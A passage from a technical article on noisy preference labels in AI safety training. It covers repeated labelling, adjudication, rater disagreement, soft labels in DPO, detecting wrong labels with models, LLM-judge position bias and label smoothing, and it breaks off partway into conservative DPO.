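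In the same paper, each human-labelled pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, and the team completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At those rates, two extra labels on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $2,000 to $14,000 and take the same team about seven to ten weeks.

### Where repeated labels are worth the cost

Labelling each pair several times can restore the preference strength lost to random flips, which collecting more pairs can't do. With 20% random flips, the DPO margin on a perfectly clear-cut pair levels off at about 1.4. The limit rises to about 2.2 when each pair gets the majority label of three, and to about 4.2 when only pairs with three matching labels are kept. A larger margin matters for requests that a model should almost never fulfil, although changes to the loss can also correct for random flips.

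Single labels are often enough for an evaluation set used only to rank models. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Estimating a model's exact accuracy needs repeated labels, because random label errors pull the measured figure towards 50%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 77% against single labels with 20% independent errors, and 86% against a majority vote of three such labels.

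An evaluation may also measure how people's opinions differ, for example by checking whether a model's safety ratings match the spread of human ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) concludes that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. In simulations based on five datasets, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to distinguish two models on at least one measure per dataset, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The simulated models also gave several answers per item, so part of the benefit came from averaging out randomness in those answers.

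Those simulations treated each item's raters as separate people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used data that records who gave each label. They compared two simulated models, one of which had 30% of its answers scrambled. For comments rated for toxicity, detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 labels when the simulation ignored raters' habits across items and 2,500 when it accounted for them. One label per comment was enough in both cases.

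Comparing the full spread of safety ratings took 1,000 labels, with 100 raters for each of ten conversations. Ten conversations are too few to cover the range of harms a safety evaluation should test.

Gold items are worth labeling many times because a mistake in one can count against hundreds of raters, while a mistake in an ordinary pair affects only one training example. If raters err independently 20% of the time and the developer keeps only pairs on which all five agree, finding 20 gold items takes about 61 pairs and 305 labels. The chance that any of the 20 is wrong is then about 2%. Experts should still check the gold items for mistakes that all five raters share.

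Repeated labels can also help with rare kinds of harm, because a developer may be unable to find more examples. If a dataset has only 200 pairs about one dangerous subject, single labels with a 20% error rate leave about 40 pairs mislabeled. Taking the majority of three labels reduces that to about 21, and the majority of five to about 12.

When unsafe responses are rare, getting a second label on only the flagged ones requires especially few extra labels. If one response in 100 is unsafe, the same raters, who are right 95% of the time, each flag about six of every 100 responses, and only 16% of those flagged are unsafe. If a second rater checks the six that the first flagged, 78% of the responses that both flag are unsafe. The check adds only 6% to the number of labels, and both raters still flag 90% of the unsafe responses.

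## Resolving disagreements, and when disagreement is not error

When raters disagree about a pair, the developer can collect more votes, drop the pair, or have a senior rater or expert adjudicate. All three options treat the disagreement as a problem to remove, which makes sense if someone made a mistake but less sense if the raters understood the task and hold different views about what is harmful.

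### How adjudication works

Obi and colleagues, who labelled the values expressed in Anthropic's dialogue data, tried to prevent disputes before the main work began. Their five annotators held several rounds of discussion and practice, then independently labelled the same 200 texts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. They settled occasional later disputes by discussing them, refining the written definitions or asking a third annotator. Naming the value in a text is a different task from choosing the safer response, so safety raters may not agree as closely.

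*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's in-house experts checked safety labels without waiting for a dispute. For each of 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot, one expert gave a safety label with a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified it. A large panel of ordinary raters judged the same conversations, and its majority differed from the expert label on 34% of them. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of all the conversations, and only the panel did in 4%.

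The 34% is not the panel's error rate, because the experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels partly reflect company policy, and the conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. But the lopsided split matters when deciding which conversations to send to an adjudicator. Suppose 30% of raters would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of three raters would call it unsafe only 22% of the time, while at least one of the three would do so 66% of the time. A developer who worries most about missed dangers should therefore send the adjudicator any conversation that even one rater flags.

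An adjudicator who sees the raters' votes may just follow the majority, but one who never sees their reasons may miss something a rater noticed, such as a dangerous method. It is sensible for the adjudicator to decide before seeing the votes, then read the reasons and record any change of mind. The developer can also use the first decision to score the raters, since it was made independently of them. Having experts verify an existing label is quicker than having each one decide afresh, but the first expert's reasoning may sway the others.

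Adjudication is most useful when it also changes the guidelines. If several disputes are about whether a novelist may ask how a character builds a bomb, one written rule can settle them all, along with later ones. Someone then has to recheck the pairs labelled before the rule existed, or the dataset will contain conflicting labels.

The cost depends on how often raters disagree and how much the expert charges. The table assumes that ordinary raters err independently on 20% of pairs, and that an expert errs on 5% and charges five times as much per label. Two ordinary raters then disagree on 32% of pairs.

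| Procedure | Cost per pair, in ordinary labels | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, drop disputed pairs | 2 | 68% | 5.9% |
| Two raters, a third decides disputes | 2.32 | 100% | 10.4% |
| Add raters until three agree | 3.63 | 100% | 5.8% |
| Two raters, an expert decides disputes | 3.6 | 100% | 5.6% |

At this price, the expert is no better value than extra votes. But on hard pairs, where ordinary raters err 40% of the time, using the expert leaves 18% of labels wrong, while adding raters until three agree leaves 32% wrong at a similar cost. This comparison assumes that the expert is as accurate on hard pairs as on easy ones. The expert also never sees the pairs on which both raters made the same mistake, so it is worth sending the expert some undisputed pairs too.

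Discussion between the raters can be cheaper, and it quickly exposes a misreading because one rater can point to the sentence the other missed. It suits a team of five better than a crowd of thousands. However, the more confident rater may win the argument without being right. Once raters have talked, their labels are no longer independent evidence, so the developer should save the votes from before the discussion.

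### Do groups of people judge safety differently?

The ordinary raters in DICES were 123 people in the United States, recruited for a mix of ages and ethnic groups. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of them for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations and still disagreed a great deal.

Some groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others for perceptions of safety. They also say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items.

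For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm. On average, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that the design limits the figure for traits, because most of the variation lies between prompts. They also found that models predicted a person's ratings better when adapted to that person, which suggests that individual differences aren't pure noise. But part of this improvement could come from people using the scale differently.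 Someone who rates everything 20 points higher than average would still choose the same response in a pair.

A third study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), measured how ratings differed between groups and then trained models on those ratings. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, which means men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If half of women would call a response toxic, about 45% of men would.

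Differences within groups were large by comparison. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups tested. Recruiting a balanced set of raters can stop one group's opinions from dominating, but a single label from each group would poorly represent its members' views.

### Training on majority labels or on all the ratings

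Ali and colleagues trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on toxicity ratings that they combined in five ways. They converted the ratings into a form DPO can use and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
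| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives.

The amount of data may explain part of the result. The study had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so the consensus filter would have left only about 260. Majority voting may also have lost some responses, since three raters can easily choose three different points on a five-point scale.

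Comparing the averaged ratings with the first rater's ratings is more informative because both provide one label per response. Averaging did much better than using one rater and nearly as well as keeping everything. An average lets a dissenter shift the label, but it also cancels random errors, so we would expect it to help whether the disagreement was opinion or noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding disputed items, but only weak evidence that preserving minority opinions makes models safer. It also measured rude or hostile language, not willingness to help with dangerous requests.

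The choice of raters had a smaller effect than the method of handling their disagreements. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, less than half the gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on majority votes.

### The case that many answers express no stable preference

Preserving disagreement only preserves opinions if the raters have them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They distinguish four things that an answer may reflect:

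- A non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference: the rater forms a judgement on the spot, and it depends on whatever the wording brings to mind.
- A measurement artefact: the rater misreads the response or misunderstands the scale.
- A genuine preference, which may still be somewhat unsettled.

The paper proposes four consistency checks to tell them apart. A developer can show the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or reverse the order of the responses. The fourth check compares a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. For repeated items, the score is the share of answers that match, and answers on a 100-point scale match if they are within about 15 points of each other.

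Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repeat check to PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team examined only inconsistent answers. The classification also relied partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange.

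PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared ratings within three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. But the average ratings of those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so raters may have seen a real difference between them. A pair about security research is better evidence of inconsistent rating, because its averages were nearly equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points.

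The paper claims that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but its appendix doesn't support that number. In a simulation with panels of five, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 prompts when they came from the less consistent half. Only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. Some changes would also occur by chance. For example, if 100 raters split 52 to 48 on a prompt, a random half of them would have the opposite majority about 27% of the time.

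A deeper problem is that the analysis can't separate inconsistent scoring from real differences between prompts, because nobody rates the same item twice. It measures inconsistency by taking the variance of a rater's scores across prompts on one theme, such as harm to children, and dividing it by the variance expected for random groups of that rater's scores. Suppose five prompts on a theme range from harmless to extremely dangerous. A careful rater might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 800. If this rater's scores are equally spread over the whole dataset, the ratio is 1, which the paper interprets as weakly structured or absent preferences. Someone with the same overall spread who scores the five prompts 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 gets a ratio of 0.06 and looks very consistent.

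Scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, which could help explain why the raters classed as more consistent gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. But removing the less consistent raters could equally well remove people who distinguish between mild and severe cases, or who hold a more permissive view.

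### Does self-consistency separate error from honest difference?

Real repeats can help, because they separate answers that change from answers that last. Suppose that a share q of raters would choose response A if they made no slips, the rest would choose B, and each answer flips independently with probability ε. Let m be the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice, and a the chance that two raters agree. Then

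2m − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² and 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)²(2q − 1)².

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the slips:

(2a − 1) / (2m − 1) = (2q − 1)².

For example, suppose raters match each other 58% of the time on a certain kind of pair but match their own earlier labels on repeats 82% of the time. The agreement rate alone would imply a flip rate of 30%, but the repeats give a slip rate of only 10%. The ratio is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25, so the underlying opinions split 75 to 25, and this split accounts for most of the disagreement.

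But a rater can repeat a wrong answer, and the calculation will count a habit such as always picking the longer response as an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that raters can consistently apply an odd interpretation of the criteria. Careful raters may also waver on near-ties. Self-consistency therefore separates passing reactions from settled ones, but the developer still needs the raters' reasons and a written policy to tell a settled mistake from a legitimate opinion.

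The check is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their answers. They estimate that 500 repeats in a project of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which at a 5% rate requires 300 to 400 labels from each person. Even with 20 repeats, a measured match rate of 82% has a standard error of nearly 9 points. Projects with many occasional raters can pool repeats across raters to study types of pair, but they can't reliably grade individual raters.

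### One borderline pair, four treatments

Raters placed one security prompt from PluriHarms almost exactly in the middle of the harm scale. The user asks how a researcher would take apart a closed-source app to look for weaknesses, without exploiting them. Suppose response A explains the purpose of such work and how to report flaws but gives no techniques, while response B describes the steps and tools. Suppose also that the guidelines don't mention security research and that six out of ten raters prefer A.

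A soft label records this vote as 0.6 instead of declaring A the winner. If s is the margin of A over B, the DPO loss for the pair becomes

−0.6 log σ(s) − 0.4 log σ(−s).

The loss is lowest when σ(s) = 0.6, which gives s = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training on all ten votes separately has the same effect on average.

| Treatment | Where training on this pair pushes the margin of A over B | What the model learns |
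|---|---|---|
| Majority label: A | ever higher | to prefer the cautious answer, as if the vote had been unanimous |
| Adjudicated label: B | ever lower | that the policy allows technical help with legitimate research |
| Soft label: 0.6 for A | towards 0.41 | a limited preference for the cautious answer |
| Exclusion | nowhere | nothing from this pair; other pairs decide |

The adjudicated label is based on the assumption that the expert sides with the minority. If the expert writes a rule matching that decision, it will affect every similar pair, which is useful if the rule is right but spreads the mistake if it is wrong.

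A soft label of 0.6 can train the model to favor A over B by much more than 60 to 40. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.41 multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model was equally likely to write either response, the trained model would write A in about 98% of the cases where it writes one of the two. The trained odds would match the vote only with β = 1 and a reference model at even odds.

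Vote shares from small panels are also unreliable. If 60% of all potential raters prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the soft label will be the same as a hard label. Slips can create apparent disagreement where there is none. If a prompt clearly asks for help with a crime, one slip among ten votes lowers the label to 0.9 and limits the margin to 2.2.

Giving the pair a soft label of 0.5 keeps the odds of A and B close to those of the reference model, while excluding it lets other training pairs change them. If the remaining data contains many refusals to help hackers, the model may then start to refuse security researchers as well.

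Asking the same raters again can help the developer choose how to handle a disagreement. If they stick to their answers about the security prompt, more votes will only measure the split more precisely. The developer then has to decide the policy, and an adjudicated label and a written rule make sense. If the raters keep changing their minds, the prompt may need more context, such as who owns the app. Excluding the pair until someone rewrites the prompt is safer than training on a narrow majority. Soft labels are better for questions where the developer doesn't want to impose a rule, such as whether a mildly rude joke is acceptable.

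## Using models to find and correct wrong labels

Second labels, gold items and adjudication take people's time, so developers can rarely apply them to a whole dataset. A model can score every pair with little human effort. Developers then pick out the pairs whose scores most strongly suggest a wrong label, and drop them, flip their labels or give them soft labels.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10% of labels are flipped, and a detector catches 80% of the flipped labels but also wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of 100 pairs, 10 have flipped labels, and the detector flags 8 of them. It also flags 9 of the 90 correct labels. More than half of the 17 flagged labels are therefore correct.

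Dropping all 17 pairs leaves 83, of which 2 have flipped labels, so the flip rate falls to 2.4%. Flipping all 17 labels instead corrects 8 but makes 9 correct labels wrong, which raises the flip rate to 11%.

The best treatment depends on the flip rate. The table shows the results of using the same detector on 100 pairs. The information in each result is the number of pairs times (1 − 2ε)², so 100 clean labels would score 100.

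| Flip rate before cleaning | Flagged labels that are really flipped | Information if left alone | If flagged pairs are dropped | If flagged labels are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 92 | 87 | 63 |
| 10% | 47% | 64 | 75 | 61 |
| 30% | 77% | 16 | 47 | 55 |

Leaving the data alone is better at 2%, dropping the flagged pairs is better at 10%, and flipping their labels is better at 30%. This assumes that the remaining errors are random, but a detector can easily make them non-random.

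### Reward models that disagree with the label

One way to detect wrong labels is to score each pair with an ensemble, or group of models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each the same pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted each model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one, then averaged the ten differences. A negative average means the models scored the rejected response higher on average.

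The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. It was 9.16 for a request for a singer's home address, where the chosen response declined, and 0.003 for a request for a running routine, where both responses only asked what the user wanted.

To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-4 label pairs from a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, flipping the labels in the lowest group would have made about one in six of them wrong, and flipping those near zero would have corrected roughly as many labels as it made wrong.

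They also divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths made the models more accurate. This is good evidence that the labels conflicted with the usual preference in the dataset, but weaker evidence that they were wrong, because a bias shared by most raters would affect the validation labels too.

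Wang and colleagues then trained language models with four improved reward models. Some used flipped or soft labels for pairs with negative gaps. In GPT-4 evaluations, all four led to clearly better responses to harmful prompts than an ordinary reward model did. But one of the four changed only the loss and corrected no labels, so label correction doesn't explain all of the improvement.

An ensemble can miss flipped labels that its members have memorised. A developer can reduce this problem by splitting the data into ten parts and scoring each part with models trained on the other nine. A developer can also use a reward model trained on other data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied one to several open DPO datasets and found that its scores conflicted with a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories.

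### Low confidence

A confidence filter uses the size of the reward gap and ignores its direction. Gao and colleagues applied the sigmoid function σ to the gap to get the probability that the higher-scoring response is better, and dropped every pair whose probability was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs with a gap above log 4, or about 1.4.

At that threshold, the filter removed more than half the pairs, but the trained models still improved at every noise rate for the two kinds of error that are more common among close pairs. At a threshold of 0.99, the models got worse because too little data remained. For random flips, filtering didn't help at any threshold because the share of flipped labels among the remaining pairs stayed the same.

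Models may still be able to find random flips despite that last result. Gao and colleagues used the same "gold" reward model to define the correct labels and to measure confidence, so they would have caught every flip if they had checked each label against the response the model scored higher. Their filter instead removed pairs with close scores, whether or not the label was right, so it could help only when errors were concentrated in those pairs. Its success on the other two kinds of error is a best case, since real developers don't have the reward model that defines the correct labels.

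They also tested two general ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely: raising β, which keeps the trained model nearer to the reference model, and increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Raising β generally didn't help and sometimes hurt, while increasing dropout significantly worsened the results. Neither method distinguishes flipped labels from correct ones, so both also hold back learning from the correct labels.

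### High training loss

The model being trained can itself be used to detect wrong labels. If the loss on a pair stays high, the label conflicts with what the model has learnt from the other pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training and filtering. After each round, it ranks all pairs by loss and leaves out the 20% with the highest loss.

Ordinary DPO makes it difficult to identify wrong labels by their loss. Suppose 30% of labels are randomly flipped, and people would prefer the better response 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues calculate that the model's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one. Filtering takes place partway through training, when a model is unlikely to be that close.

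ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss, α σ(−s), where s is the margin and α is usually 14. This term stays below α and becomes nearly flat when s is very negative, which means the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label. Training then fits such labels less strongly, so their losses tend to stay high.

In a test on summaries with deliberately flipped labels, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth with the highest loss when the model was trained with ROPO, and about 34% when it was trained with DPO. If 20% of all labels were flipped, dropping that fifth would lower the flip rate to 10% with ROPO and 16.5% with DPO. The improvement comes from the training, because both losses fall as the margin rises and therefore rank the pairs in the same order for any one model.

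The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to those from an older OpenAI model. The researchers flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO's loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
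| ROPO's loss, filter and replacement pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss adds 3.7 points and the filter adds another 1.7. These results don't support Liang and colleagues' claim that the filter is the most effective part of their method.

The replacement pairs in the last row are meant to recover prompts that the filter discards. The researchers' example is a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because of one wrong label. For each dropped prompt, the model writes several new responses. ROPO pairs each of them with each of the two original responses, always marks the original as chosen, and adds the pair with the lowest loss. This is risky for safety data because if both original responses are harmful and the new one is a refusal, the new pair marks the refusal as worse. Choosing the pair with the lowest loss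 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Always dropping 20% of the pairs can also waste good data. If only 5% of labels are flipped, at least 15 of every 20 dropped pairs have correct labels.

### Judging the pair again

A strong language model can also score both responses to a prompt. If it scores the rejected response higher, the developer drops the pair or flips its label. The filter behind PiKacHHU instead classified each response separately as safe or unsafe.

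In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They cleaned each dataset, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for the two datasets that contain safety data.

| Pairs treated as suspicious | HH-RLHF, dropped | HH-RLHF, flipped | PKU-SafeRLHF, dropped | PKU-SafeRLHF, flipped |
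|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | 6.11 | 5.77 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| Lowest average gap from eight reward models trained on the dataset | 6.33 | 5.25 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| All six public reward models disagree with the label | 6.28 | 6.84 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| More than half of the six disagree | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8.48 | 3.18 |

Without cleaning, the scores were 6.00 for HH-RLHF and 6.32 for PKU-SafeRLHF. With these detectors, dropping suspicious pairs beat flipping them in 13 of 16 comparisons across all four datasets. Yeh and Li found that many of the suspicious pairs they read had vague prompts, which flipping can't fix. Some were already labeled correctly, so flipping them would introduce errors.

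The PKU-SafeRLHF results are hard to interpret, though. Dropping the pairs on which all six reward models disagree with the label nearly halved the score, but dropping every pair on which more than half disagree, which includes those same pairs, raised it by a third. Label quality alone is unlikely to explain this, so chance differences between training runs may be large. If so, the small gaps in the table mean very little.

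Yeh and Li suggest that several reward models do better than one judge because their votes split when both responses are harmful, which makes such pairs more likely to be dropped. But if six models each voted at random, more than half would reject the label only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge, so their rule would drop fewer of these pairs. They also recommend dropping 20 to 30% of the data, but when they varied the share from 10 to 40% for two methods on each dataset, 10% gave the highest average reward in four of the eight cases.

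Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, use a language model's internal activity to score how safe a response is, instead of asking a model for a judgment. They train a simple classifier on each layer's activity for safe and unsafe responses, then combine the results into one score. The difference between two responses' scores determines a soft label, which they recalculate during training.

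This lowered the harmful-response rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 25.7% with ordinary DPO to 21.4%, averaged across three benchmarks and two judge models. Most of the gain came from new training pairs, which the researchers made by sampling the model's own responses and ranking them with the safety score. Ordinary DPO on pairs made this way reached 22.8%, so soft labels account for only about 1.4 points.

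### When the detector learns the same mistake

A detector trained on the labels it checks picks up any mistake that most raters make, and then flags the raters who avoided it.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 500 of which concern the safe use of household chemicals. Raters chose a confident but dangerous answer in 400 of those 500. In the other 9,500 pairs, 10% of the labels are flipped at random, and the detector catches 80% of the flipped labels while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. On the chemicals pairs, the detector has learnt to rank the dangerous answers higher, so it flags the 100 correct labels and none of the 400 wrong ones.

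| | Before cleaning | After dropping flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 8,285 |
| Flip rate, whole dataset | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| Flip rate, chemicals | 80% | 100% |

Cleaning roughly halves the overall flip rate, so the trained model's average quality may well improve. But the data on chemicals no longer contains any correct labels.

Correct labels can also look suspicious just because examples like them are rare. Most prompts about killing call for caution, so a reward model may learn to score refusals higher whenever the word appears. If annotators correctly chose a helpful answer about killing a frozen computer program, that pair then gets a negative gap, and the filter removes one of the few examples that could have taught the model the exception.

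Adding more reward models doesn't solve this if they were all trained on the same labels. Public reward models may not be very independent of each other either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six reward models from the same leaderboard.

Before dropping any pairs, a developer can compare the share of flagged pairs in each sensitive subject and have people read a sample from each subject. This would catch the loss of good examples about frozen programs. It could also reveal the shared mistake about chemicals, if the readers know enough to recognise the dangerous answers. A detector trained on a small set of carefully checked human labels is a further safeguard, if the set covers the subjects where raters make mistakes.

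### Curation by people and models together

The Skywork team used such a detector to build a collection of 40 million preference pairs. In the first stage, people labelled a gold set under strict rules. They had to check factual claims with a search engine, and they could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves.

The team trained a reward model on a separate set labelled by language models, then tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, the system found up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked data. It found fewer for each pair the model got right with low confidence. Several strong language models then labelled these pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The system combined each model's repeated answers, then combined the results across models. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

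The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified labels. A pair passed the consistency check if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models' verdict or the best reward model from the first stage. The curated set contained 26 million pairs.

Experiments on the first round suggest that the human labels mattered most. Curation by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples increased their gain by 0.9 points.

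The labeling procedure also made a large difference. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when people also had notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they followed the full procedure with search and other tools. Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and the team had found differences of up to 0.6 points between these sets beforehand, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

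Unlike Yeh and Li, the Skywork team found that flipping labels helped. Adding flipped pairs from the 14 million it had discarded raised its best model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The safety score on one of those benchmarks rose only from 96.7 to 97.3. The results may differ from Yeh and Li's because the Skywork team's checks relied on verified human labels, so more of the labels it flipped may have been wrong. Also, Skywork tested reward models, while Yeh and Li tested language models trained on the pairs.

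### Checking labels that models write

When a language model writes the original labels, its verdict can depend on which response comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time.

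The direction and size of the bias vary between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on summaries and counted the cases in which swapping the responses revealed an order effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases, and it picked whichever response came second both times in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 cases and favoured the second response much less strongly. Developers therefore have to test the particular judge and prompt they use.

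Randomising the order of the responses stops position bias from consistently favouring one source, but the judge still makes the errors. Suppose a judge always picks the second response on 30% of pairs, and on the rest picks the same response in either order and is right 90% of the time. With random order, 22% of its labels are wrong. If the developer runs the judge in both orders and keeps only matching verdicts, 70% of the pairs remain and 10% of their labels are wrong. This doubles the number of judge calls, and it probably removes many close pairs, where order is most likely to matter.

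Repeating the question in the same order instead addresses random variation between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common one. It took 11 repetitions to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so judges should be more consistent on typical pairs.

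A majority of repeated verdicts can still be wrong. In the same experiment, the two models' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of tasks, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that order bias can also persist when verdicts are repeated.

People therefore still need to spot-check labels, including those on pairs that no model flagged. Yeh and Li point out that they couldn't measure how many wrong labels their methods missed, because nobody had verified the labels. Checking a modest sample would give a rough estimate. In the example at the start of this section, the 83 unflagged pairs in every 100 include 2 flipped labels, so experts who checked 200 unflagged pairs would expect to find about 5 flips. Together with a good estimate of how many flagged labels are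 wrong, this would put the share of flips caught at roughly 73 to 88%, allowing one standard error either way.

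## Label smoothing and conservative DPO

Some flipped labels get past every check, so developers also change the loss to limit the harm from wrong labels. The simplest change is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Researchers first used it to train image classifiers.

A classifier gives each class a probability. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The network can approach these targets only by making its scores ever more extreme. Label smoothing lowers the target for the labelled class to 1 − ε + ε/K and raises each of the others to ε/K, where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001.

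In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton trace label smoothing to Inception, an image-recognition network, and note that it later helped in speech recognition and translation. They found that smoothing brought networks' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, but that networks trained with it were worse teachers for smaller networks trained to copy them. In *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020), Chen, Ziyin and colleagues studied training data with some wrong labels. Their theory identifies a benefit from smoothing in that setting and predicts a single best value of ε, and they report that their experiments confirmed the prediction.

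### The conservative loss

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied the idea to preference pairs in a 2023 note, which Chowdhury and colleagues use as a starting point for their own work. Suppose that each label is right with probability 1 − ε. The developer doesn't know which labels are wrong, so conservative DPO (cDPO) gives every pair a weighted average of the loss for the label as recorded and the loss for the opposite label:

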